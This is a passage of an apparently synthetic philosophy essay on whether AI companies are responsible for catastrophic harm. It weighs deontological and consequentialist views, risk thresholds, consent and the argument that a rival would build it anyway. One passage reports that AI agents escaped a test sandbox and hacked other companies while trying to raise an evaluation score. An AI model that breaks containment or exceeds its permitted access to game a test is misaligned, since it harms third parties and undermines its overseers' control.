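# Responsibility for Harm in Decisions to Build Advanced AI: Deontological and Consequentialist Accounts

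## What is in dispute, and what do the two kinds of theory mean by harm?

A company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may believe that its technology could cause a catastrophe, and may know that rival companies are developing the same thing. It then has to choose whether to continue. If it continues and the catastrophe happens, it has contributed to harm that might have happened anyway. If it stops, it loses whatever influence it had and leaves the work to its rivals. Moral philosophers judge such a choice in two broad ways. Consequentialists judge it by its results. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best available result, so they also consider what the company itself does, to whom, and how its actions lead to the harm.

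Several companies were in this position in late 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed largely agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country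 not to slow down alone. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard term for a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building it deprives humanity of the benefits or hands AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast is reckless. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants a pause in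 AI research as soon as possible, followed by a strong effort to reach an international deal, with a slow resumption only if China seems set on racing regardless.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic while holding a view of the technology close to Coxon's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives the technology a double-digit chance of destroying the future of the human species. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. In a footnote that captures the philosophical dispute, he adds that working at an institution that does more harm than good might still have good consequences, but that this would leave open whether the work was "deontologically permissible".

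### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, or can be expected to be. For a consequentialist, harm is a loss that leaves somebody with less life, health or happiness than they could have had. The loss counts according to its size and probability, and who caused it matters only as far as that affects the outcome.

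About eight billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about eighty million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Hubinger's figure estimates the total risk, but a consequentialist needs to know how the risk would differ if the company stopped building. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if the company continues and 11 percent if it stops, because more careless rivals would then set the pace. Other things being equal, the company should continue, even though its own system may be the one that kills everybody. If the risk after stopping were 9 percent instead, it should stop. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a percentage point, which is one reason why equally frightened consequentialists reach opposite conclusions.

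Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) classes it among theories of what we ought to do, as opposed to what kind of person to be. Rawling's *Deontology* contrasts it with consequentialism through a case in which intentionally killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from intentionally killing many more. A consequentialist wants as few such killings as possible and may conclude that you are morally required to kill. A strict deontologist thinks you must not. For the deontologist, the rule against killing is a *constraint*, meaning that an agent may not break it even to reduce the number of times that others break it. A company that builds a dangerous system to stop a more reckless company from building a worse one is reasoning like Rawling's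 consequentialist.

Many deontologists are less strict than this. Moderate deontologists accept what Rawling calls threshold constraints, which forbid a kind of act only up to a certain point. A moderate deontologist might refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to kill one to save a million. The position still differs from consequentialism, because below the threshold a net gain in lives does not justify the killing.

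The threshold rarely matters for ordinary wrongs, because hardly any come near it. But AI's builders and their critics both say that the fate of the whole species is at stake, so a great deal depends on how a moderate defines the threshold. If the constraint yields whenever the expected number of lives saved exceeds a fixed figure such as a million, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk exceeds it eighty times over. If it yields only when the lives saved are many times the lives taken, the same cut may fail, because the company's own systems could account for more expected deaths than its presence in the race prevents. Two moderate deontologists with identical beliefs about AI could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

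### Doing, allowing and benefiting

Deontologists need some account of which acts the constraints rule out. Most begin from the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, according to which the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, defends it with a pair of cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In the first case, a boulder blocks the only road. Bob pushes it aside, and it rolls away and kills Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he leaves the car where it is and Victor dies. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder in the first case but may refuse to sacrifice himself in the second, although in both cases his choice determines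 which of the two men dies.

A person can allow harm by acting as well as by keeping still. Woollard borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a man grabs a rich stranger's wallet to pay for an operation that would save him from disfigurement. The stranger chases the man and takes the wallet back, but in doing so he only allows the disfigurement. On Woollard's analysis, an agent does harm when a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm, as the push is part of the sequence that kills Victor. He merely allows harm when every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition, like the absence of a wall that would have stopped the boulder.

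She argues that this line matters morally because our bodies belong to us. If other people may damage my body whenever that would be best overall, my body is a common resource and not really mine. Consequentialists reject the doctrine, and they can point to the failures to prevent harm that it excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if allowing harm is as bad as doing it, there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

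Shelly Kagan noticed that the doctrine cannot explain everything deontologists want it to explain. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate his point with a case of Philippa Foot's called Rescue. A driver is hurrying to a beach where the incoming tide threatens five people. The only path that will get her there in time is narrow, and someone walking on it cannot get out of the way. Most people believe that she must not run over that person, even though she cannot save the five otherwise.

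The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing seems to explain why, since killing one person may be worse than letting five die. But the driver who carries on actively benefits the five by rescuing them, and the doctrine doesn't cover how doing harm compares with doing good.

Invented weights make the gap visible. Let the reason against killing a person weigh 10 and the reason against letting a person die weigh 1. Killing one (10) is then worse than letting five die (5), and the driver should stop. Now ask how much the reason in favour of saving a life weighs. Nothing so far prevents the answer from being 10 as well, in which case five rescues count 50 in favour of driving on, against 10 for stopping, and the constraint has vanished. To keep it, deontologists need a further principle, the harm-benefit asymmetry: the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving others benefits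 of the same size. A slight asymmetry would not be enough for Rescue, either. With five people on the beach, the harm has to outweigh an equal benefit more than five times over. (The sum also assumes that moral reasons add up like weights on a scale. Kagan himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, has attacked that assumption, so the numbers show where the gap lies and prove nothing about its size.)

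The two asymmetries apply to the main reasons that builders give. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Those cures would be a benefit, and someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry will not let them cancel an equal number of deaths that the company causes. He also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Standing aside would allow a harm, and under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing a company has weaker reasons against allowing harm than against doing comparable harm itself. A deontologist who thinks that building AI is a way of doing harm will therefore give both reasons less weight than a consequentialist would. This conclusion depends on seeing building AI as a way of doing harm, and a builder may hope and expect that its work will cause no harm at all.

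The companies also do not intend a catastrophe, which makes the doctrine of double effect relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* states it, the doctrine sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The lack of bad intent is never enough by itself, because the good must also be in proportion to the harm and the agent must look for less harmful ways of achieving it.

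### Worse off than what?

Both kinds of theory still need a definition of harm. The natural one is the counterfactual account, on which an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent not done it. This fits most cases, including Bob's, since Victor would have lived if Bob had left the boulder alone.

The counterfactual account of harm has trouble with harms that would have happened anyway. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, in an example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing, in the same way, at the same time. Howard-Snyder aimed the example at a theory of the difference between doing and allowing, but it is just as damaging to the counterfactual account. The prisoner is no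 worse off than he would have been without Franz's act, so the account absurdly implies that Franz has not harmed him. Franz killed him, and this is no less wrong because Hans would otherwise have done it.

AI companies are in something like Franz's position with respect to one another, with the large difference that none of them wants the harm. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose that one of them builds a system that kills everyone, and that a rival would have built an equally deadly one three months later. The counterfactual account then implies that the company has harmed each victim only by taking three months of life, and that the rival, which never finished its system, has harmed nobody.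 On this account, a company that destroys the world does very little harm if its rivals are reckless enough that one of them would soon have done the same.

One can try to repair the account by changing what the act is compared with, and the choice of comparison matters for companies' claims about themselves. Amodei says Anthropic was meant to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Philosophers have also used the agent's nonexistence as a baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing, but Kagan gives a counterexample. A new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king plainly let him die rather than killing him. A world without the agent often differs in many other ways too. Carlsmith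 similarly notes that imagining the AI industry without Anthropic means imagining what all its current staff would be doing instead. Even if the company's existence has made the world safer so far, that bears on the decision to found it. Training the next model is a separate decision, which should be compared with not training it.

The counterfactual comparison is less of a problem for consequentialists than for deontologists. Consequentialists use it to rank options and do not need the word "harm" to identify a wrongdoer. A deontologist who wants to say that Franz violated his prisoner's rights needs another account of what Franz did to him, one that does not depend on what Hans had planned to do.

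### Four questions about responsibility

The word "responsible" makes all this harder to argue about, because it can refer to any of four things:

1. Did the act cause the harm?
2. Was the act permissible?
3. Does the agent deserve blame?
4. Who must pay for the damage or repair it?

A real incident shows how questions about cause, permissibility, blame and compensation can have different answers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's test was a cause of the break-ins in the sense that they would not have happened without it. Whether it was permissible to run the test depends on what OpenAI could have known, what precautions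 it took and what the test was worth. Whether the staff are to blame depends on what they actually knew and why they acted as they did. Whatever the answers, someone has to pay for the clean-up, and the law often assigns that cost to a party who did nothing wrong, such as an employer whose employee causes harm on the job.

People most often confuse whether an act is permissible with how much blame it deserves. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compares your right against the police entering your home without permission with your right against ordinary citizens doing so. The right against the police is easier to override. But an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour, because blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. Similarly, doing harm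 is harder to justify than allowing it, on Quinn's view, but a company that lets a catastrophe happen without justification could deserve as much blame as one that causes it.

Coxon makes this kind of complaint about his two employers in a post that Nolan quotes. He wrote that neither company is acting responsibly, but that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first". If building is wrong in these conditions, it is wrong for both companies, but the grounds for blame differ. OpenAI's staff would be to blame for failing to grasp what they are doing, and Anthropic's for understanding it and continuing anyway. It is far from obvious which is worse.

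After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. Compensation can deter smaller disasters, such as the Hugging Face break-in, or repair the harm they cause, but for extinction a company could only act beforehand, by buying insurance or accepting limits on what it builds.

### Where responsibility might stop

A builder can accept every definition given so far and still argue that its responsibility does not extend to a catastrophe. Such arguments appeal to three limits on responsibility.

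The first disputed limit concerns other contributors. A dozen companies, their investors and their suppliers may all contribute to the same disaster, and each can say that the disaster did not depend on its part. Omissions are another disputed limit. A company that stays out of the race, or leaves it, may fail to prevent a harm it could have made less likely, and a consequentialist will count that failure against it in a way that most deontologists will not. The last limit concerns long causal chains. Woollard remarks that we do not usually say a person has done or allowed a harm if it came about through a series of unlikely coincidences, or wholly through somebody else's independent will. A catastrophe from AI might well come about in both ways at once, years after the decision to build, through the actions of thieves, customers and rival states, and through the machines' own choices.

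## Is building a dangerous technology a way of doing harm, or only of taking a risk?

Bob knows that the boulder will kill Victor when he pushes it, but a company that trains a new AI model doesn't know that the model will kill anyone. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody thinks humanity is nine times more likely to survive, and if a disaster does happen, another company's model may cause it. So a builder can agree that doing harm is very hard to justify but claim that it is only taking a risk, not doing harm.

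That defence fails if the model does kill people. The company will then have done harm, just as Bob would have killed Victor if he had pushed the boulder without checking whether anyone was on the road. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, distinguishes objective from subjective permissibility. An act is objectively permissible if it is permissible given all the facts, including those nobody knows yet, and subjectively permissible if it is permissible given the agent's imperfect information. His example is a firefighter who lights a controlled burn to protect a town from later bushfires. Lighting it is objectively wrong if the wind will turn and blow the fire towards the town. It may still be subjectively permissible if nobody has any reason to expect the wind to turn, but probably not if a reliable forecast has predicted the change.

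A company has to decide before it knows how things will turn out, so only subjective permissibility can guide it. It does have forecasts, some from its own staff, and Hubinger's is alarming. Lazar thinks the probabilities that matter may be those an agent would hold after doing the morally appropriate amount of research. That standard would stop a company from keeping its estimate low by not doing the research. Deontologists therefore need to explain how a constraint against doing harm applies to a chance of doing harm. Lazar, a deontologist, complains that they have never offered a systematic account.

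### Bans and thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that debates about cases without uncertainty often suggest principles that are hard to extend to uncertain cases. For example, the principle that killing an innocent person is always wrong doesn't settle whether an act with a tiny chance of killing one is wrong.

A ban on killing that covered every act with any chance of causing death would forbid driving. Drivers expose everyone they pass to a small risk of death, and as Lazar points out, they may do it just to buy a bar of chocolate. A ban that covered only acts certain to cause death would never apply. Even a gunman who aims at your head and pulls the trigger is, strictly speaking, only taking a risk with your life, because the gun might misfire. Everyone who does harm takes a risk at the moment of acting, so builders can't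 defend themselves just by saying that they are only taking a risk. They also have to address how big the risk is and what it is for.

The natural compromise is a probability threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using a case that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) describe in their reply. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Shooting may be legitimate defence if the skier means to kill the ten, but it kills an innocent person if the skier has no idea they are there, and nobody knows for sure which is true. On the threshold view, we may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough.

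Suppose the threshold is 5 percent. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to kill ten people, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. Under this view, we may shoot each skier if the shots are considered separately, since 4 is less than 5. But if we treat the two shots as a single act, we may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84 percent.

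Aboodi and colleagues reply that constraints protect individual people, each with their own rights. Each skier can object to being shot despite a 4 percent chance of being innocent, but there is no third person to object to the 7.84 percent chance that at least one of them is innocent. The combined figure therefore has no moral weight, and the inconsistency disappears.

This reply works well for skiers but much less well for AI companies. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a company trains ten models in succession, each with a 0.9 percent chance of killing everyone. Each model is under the threshold, but the chance that one of the ten kills everyone is about 8.6 percent. This time the same people bear the risk at every step, so each of them can complain about the whole 8.6 percent. A company could stay under the threshold just by developing its technology in smaller steps. The obvious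 fix is to apply the threshold to the whole series, but then somebody has to decide whether the series is one company's models this year, its models over a decade, or the whole industry's models.

A company could use a similar trick within a single decision. If an agent may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1 percent, Lazar asks, what stops the agent from dividing a bad outcome into more specific versions until each falls below that threshold? A 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be divided into twenty different catastrophes, each with a probability of half a percent.

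The size of the harm matters too. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone about to press a button that brings a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. The person then learns that the button might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. This is plainly a reason to reconsider, and a fixed threshold cannot explain why. Lazar considers and rejects thresholds at greater length in *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on the ethics of killing.

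### Weighing a chance of doing harm

Lazar's alternative borrows from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. The agent lists the ways the world might be and judges how strongly moral reasons would favour or oppose the act in each case. The agent then multiplies the strength of those reasons by the probability of that case and adds up the results.

This sounds like consequentialism but differs in what goes into the ranking. A description of an outcome can include who did what to whom, and the agent's reasons can be *agent-relative*, meaning they apply to that agent with special force. My reason not to kill someone can be much stronger than my reason to stop you from killing someone. A world in which I kill one person then ranks below a world in which you kill two, at least in deciding what I should do.

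Lazar rejects the objection that lives can't be compared with anything else, because refusing to compare them has absurd results once risk is involved. He imagines that the only way to save a national park from mining is to set off a bomb that will kill an innocent person. If natural beauty and human life are incomparable, we can't say which matters more. We also can't say what to do if the bomb has only a one-in-a-million chance of hurting anyone, because any fraction of an incomparable thing is also incomparable. Since almost every choice carries some tiny chance of involving two incomparable things, we could never rationally choose anything.

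In the last section's example, the risk of extinction is 10 percent if a company continues and 11 percent if it stops, so a consequentialist tells it to continue. Lazar's method also depends on who would cause the catastrophe. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points come from the company's own system and 6 from its rivals' systems, and that the company, when deciding, gives a catastrophe it causes three times the weight of one it fails to prevent. The table includes a second, safer builder for comparison. All the numbers are invented, and lower scores are better.

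| Option | Risk from own system | Risk from rivals | Total risk | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0% | 11% | 11% | 11 |
| Build | 4% | 6% | 10% | (3 × 4) + 6 = 18 |
| Build more safely | 1% | 6% | 7% | (3 × 1) + 6 = 9 |

The first builder should stop, even though stopping makes extinction more likely. The safer builder may go ahead. In general, building comes out better than stopping when it cuts the risk from everyone else by more than the company's own risk multiplied by the weight on doing harm. The first builder cuts the rivals' risk by 5 points and adds 4 of its own, so its case collapses as soon as the weight exceeds 1.25. A deontologist hardly has to believe in the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing at all to reject it. (Whether a company may claim credit for what its rivals would otherwise have done is a separate matter, and the table simply assumes that it may.)

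Most people judge that the driver in Rescue must not run over one person to save five, which requires the weight to be a factor above five. At six, even the safer builder scores 12 and should stop. But the driver in Rescue is sure to kill, and Lazar gives a reason to think the factor shrinks as the probability of killing falls. He holds that a killing is worse the more likely the killer thought it was, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them greater disrespect. Somebody who imposes a 1 percent risk shows less disrespect than the driver would, so a factor of six may be too harsh on the safer builder. It would be harder to say this for a company whose own safety staff speak of a risk of 10 percent or more.

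Lazar also thinks we should be more averse to risk when the worst case is very bad. He imagines a villain who threatens two people and offers a choice between flipping a coin and rolling a die. The coin flip will kill both or neither, and the die roll will kill exactly one. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but someone who cares especially about the worst case will roll the die. By the same logic, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies could be worse than the certain death of 800 million people. A builder who accepts this must give more weight to extinction and less to cures. It doesn't follow that the builder should stop, because in the example extinction can happen whether or not the builder stops.

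Unlike a standard decision theorist, Lazar does not think that agents must always do what is best in expectation. One rule he proposes lets an agent do something worse if the better act would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent. An AI company might appeal to this rule, since by stopping it would lose its business and its staff would lose a great deal of money. But Lazar also says that a parent may not save their own child by diverting a runaway trolley onto two strangers. If saving one's child does not justify killing two people, saving a company does not justify a 4 percent chance of killing eight billion.

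### Could everyone expect to gain?

So far the calculation has treated harm as a total. Some deontologists object to totals and want an act to be justifiable to each person separately. In the philosopher Johann Frick's version, the justification is *ex ante*, meaning that it appeals to each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A vaccine example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a disease kills forty children in every 100,000, and a vaccine prevents all of those deaths but itself kills one child in 100,000. Someone who gives it to millions of children will almost certainly kill some of them. Yet the vaccine improved each child's chances, and no parent could have reasonably objected at the time.

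Building AI would meet this standard if it improved everybody's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that it might do so even at very high levels of risk. He compares it to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but the patient will soon die without it. He points out that 170,000 people already die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

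His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

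Ex ante justification is owed to each person, though, and an average can hide differences between people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. His formula gives the highest risk worth running for three people with different amounts of life left, depending on how much life AI would add.

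| Years left without AI | AI adds 5 years | AI adds 20 years | AI extends life to 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.7% | 25% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 71.4% | 99.4% |

At a 10 percent risk, everyone gains if AI adds twenty or more years of life. If it adds only five, a young adult is worse off and can reasonably object, while an eighty-year-old would still be wise to accept the risk. The ex ante case for building AI therefore depends on very large medical gains that reach everyone. Curing most major diseases, as Amodei hopes AI will do, would not by itself extend anyone's life to 1,400 years.

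Judging the gamble by life expectancy also makes it look too attractive. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even if they were also offered $10,000. When he adjusts for this, and for people's tendency to care less about the distant future, the optimal wait in his models is longer in many cases.

The option of waiting raises a harder problem than any of these figures do. On the strict definition that MacAskill and Mogensen use, an act has this kind of justification only if it is at least as good as every alternative, in expectation, for every person affected. The alternatives to building now include building later. Suppose that launching today carries a 10 percent risk and that five more years of safety work would halve it. A healthy 20-year-old can expect 1,260 years of life from a launch today and about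 1,330 from a launch in five years, so she should want to wait. A patient with one year to live can also expect 1,260 years from a launch today, but only one year if the launch is delayed. No launch date is best for both of them, so no decision about AI could pass the strict test in a world that contains both.

A looser version compares the strength of people's objections. According to the abstract of *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the view requires us to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim depends on how much a policy is worth to that person in expectation. In the example, the 20-year-old would lose 70 expected years if the launch goes ahead today, and the patient would lose 1,259 if it doesn't. The patient's claim is far stronger, and since the view compares claims one by one rather than adding them up, that claim would remain the strongest even if every other person on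 Earth were 20 and healthy. One dying patient's claim could require everyone to accept double the risk of extinction. The paper argues more broadly that the view has implications its natural supporters would find very hard to accept, and it recommends an *ex post* approach, which starts from the harms and benefits people actually end up with.

People may also refuse the bet for reasons that a count of life-years leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he is 58, an age at which he should accept a very high risk under Bostrom's simple model. He reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, and he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

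### The ambulance that does not brake

An action might not be justified even if it improved everyone's chances. Bostrom's arithmetic does not depend on everybody living or dying together. A programme that killed 90 people in every hundred, chosen at random, and gave the other ten 1,400 years each would give each person an expected 140 years, which is more than even a newborn can expect now. Judging only by our own prospects, each of us should welcome the programme, but whoever carried it out would kill more than seven billion people.

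MacAskill and Mogensen make the same kind of objection with a gentler case, adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community is considering buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian whenever running the pedestrian over would save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian and equally likely to need an ambulance, so the purchase improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it clear that the community may not run such a service, for the same reason that the driver in Rescue may not drive on.

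One could object that the case feels wrong only because the community is using a machine to get around a rule that would bind a human driver. The principle behind this objection, which MacAskill and Mogensen compare to a point of Frick's, is that anything standing in for a human agent must obey the same constraints as the human. In reply, they suppose instead that the community buys this model because it is usually faster, or that the law requires every vehicle in the country to be self-driving, so that nobody thinks of the AI as replacing a driver. They find the purchase just as objectionable with these changes.

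If they are right, better prospects for everyone do not cancel a constraint on doing harm. But ordinary ambulances also run people over sometimes, and nobody thinks a town wrongs its residents by buying one. The makers of the special ambulance, by contrast, have decided in advance that it will drive over people when doing so saves more lives. One can condemn that decision and still accept ex ante justification for accidents, as with the vaccine. AI companies are trying to build systems that avoid harming people, so their position is closer to that of a town that buys an ordinary ambulance from an engineer who admits to a one-in-ten chance that it will run down the entire population. The Ambulance case does not show that this is wrong, but it does rule out the easy argument that it must be permissible if everyone gains on average.

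### Murder, surgery and consent

Another difference between Bostrom's patient and humanity is that someone asks the patient whether to operate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate. People want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, or a world that they can understand. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral perspective implies and would not argue that it is the correct one.

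People in the AI safety debate had already argued over the same analogy in 2025, in the comments on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of the campaigner's short posts on the forum LessWrong. A commenter whom another participant calls Ben argued that building an "extinction machine" is wrong, and that a company cannot excuse it by being slightly more likely than its competitors to pull back. He compared it to murder. If an assassin is about to kill two people and offers to spare one of them if you kill the other, you still may not kill. People in this debate call such a rule a *deontological bar*, meaning that people must not break it even when breaking it seems to have better results.

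Ben agreed with his opponent that we should ultimately judge things by their consequences, so he is not a deontologist in the philosophers' sense. He defends strict rules because people are bad at predicting consequences, especially when they have a clever reason for making an exception, and so do better by following the rule. His opponent replied that they still disagreed, but now about which rules have the best consequences. The opponent also thought murder was a poor comparison, because a person you refrain from murdering stays alive, whereas if one company refrains from building dangerous AI, another company's AI might still kill humanity. The opponent thought it was better to compare building AI to performing a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness, where a surgeon can reasonably introduce a new risk of death if the patient's overall risk goes down.

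Ben answered that operating on a dying person without their consent is wrong, and that if the patient dies, the family can sue the surgeon. He thought the rule against building a "doomsday machine" was simple and obvious, and saw no need for a new principle to cover AI companies. His opponent agreed that consent is one of the recognised exceptions to rules against endangering people, and proposed another. It would sometimes permit an act that adds risks of its own if a terrible outcome may well happen anyway and the person acting honestly believes, after allowing for their own biases, that they can make that outcome less likely. The opponent would still call a company highly reckless if it were the only one able to cause extinction and could end the danger by stopping.

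Ben's rule may not cover the companies, because "doomsday machine" suggests a device whose purpose is destruction, and the companies are trying to make something useful that might end the world. If the rule forbids anything with any chance of ending the world, it has the same problem that driving posed for the ban on killing. If it forbids only machines above a certain level of danger, it needs a threshold. Ben describes the plans he is attacking as races to build something with, say, a more than 20 percent chance of causing an extinction-level event. A threshold of 20 percent would forbid building the technology on some estimates of the danger but allow it on others, such as 10 percent. The vagueness is less damaging for Ben than it would be for an absolutist, because he wants a line that people will hold to under pressure, and such a line can be useful without being exact.

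His point about consent does not depend on any threshold. Either complaint, about consent or about prospects, can hold without the other. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her even if the operation succeeds and adds twenty years to her life. A climber who agrees to a dangerous ascent has no complaint against his guide, even though the climb lowers his life expectancy. So even someone who does well in every column of Bostrom's calculation can object that an AI company had no right to make the bet for her.

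Another commenter in the thread, explaining Ben's view without endorsing it, suggested that loud public warnings can work like a request for consent. A company that says "please stop me by shutting down this industry" and is not stopped has at least told society what it is doing and given it the chance to refuse. This seems far too generous to the company. A surgeon does not get a patient's permission by announcing the operation in the hospital lobby and going ahead if nobody intervenes. Most of the people at risk have never heard the warning, and those who have cannot individually do anything about it.

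It might be more useful to ask what people would say if they understood the risk. One participant guessed that there would be riots around the world if the public learned that companies were creating minds with a double-digit percent chance of killing everyone. Another replied that nuclear weapons had carried a single-digit percent chance of killing everyone, and asked whether the same reasoning predicted worldwide riots against their creators. Neither could be sure how people would react to AI, and guessing what people would say is a poor substitute for asking them.

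Nobody can get consent from eight billion people, and requiring unanimous consent would let one person veto any vaccine or road. Societies normally deal with this through public authority. Drivers do not ask each pedestrian for permission, but they drive under laws that pedestrians had some part in making and can vote to change. Ben's opponent cited governments that kept nuclear weapons or rolled out COVID-19 vaccines despite some risk of making things worse, and anticipated the objection that voters had elected those governments but not Anthropic. The opponent answered that uranium miners and vaccine manufacturers also took part, and nobody elected them either. But the miners and manufacturers were carrying out a public decision, which an AI company is not doing when it decides for itself how much danger is acceptable. Even a US law would represent only Americans, who make up less than a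 twentieth of the people at risk.

A builder can reply that the patient with a year to live did not consent to a delay either, so a government that bans superintelligence also decides her fate without her agreement. She may well have a grievance, but under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing it is weaker than that of someone the technology kills. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to leave her alone.

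## Is it a justification that someone else would build it anyway?

A surgeon who declines to operate does the patient little good if a less skilled surgeon will operate anyway. AI companies often see themselves in this position, and it has affected what they are willing to promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful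 companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work.

This is a form of the replaceability argument, according to which an act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do the same thing, or something worse. For an AI company it goes like this:

1. If this company does not build the system, a rival will build one that is at least as dangerous.
2. So the outcome will be no worse if this company builds than if it does not.
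3. An act is permissible if it makes the outcome no worse.
4. So this company may build.

Consequentialists more or less accept that an act is permissible if it makes the outcome no worse, but they would compare building with everything else the company could do, not just with staying out. Deontologists reject this principle. Both can also question whether rivals would build the same thing, and whether the company would replace a rival or only join it.

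### The chemist and the arms dealer

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses the argument using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better without the research but says, correctly, that it will go ahead whether or not he joins. His contribution may be large, but someone else would have contributed just as much. Glover contrasts the scientist's attitude with that of Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Solzhenitsyn's attitude is admirable in a dissident, but it can look self-indulgent when refusing does nothing for the people at risk.

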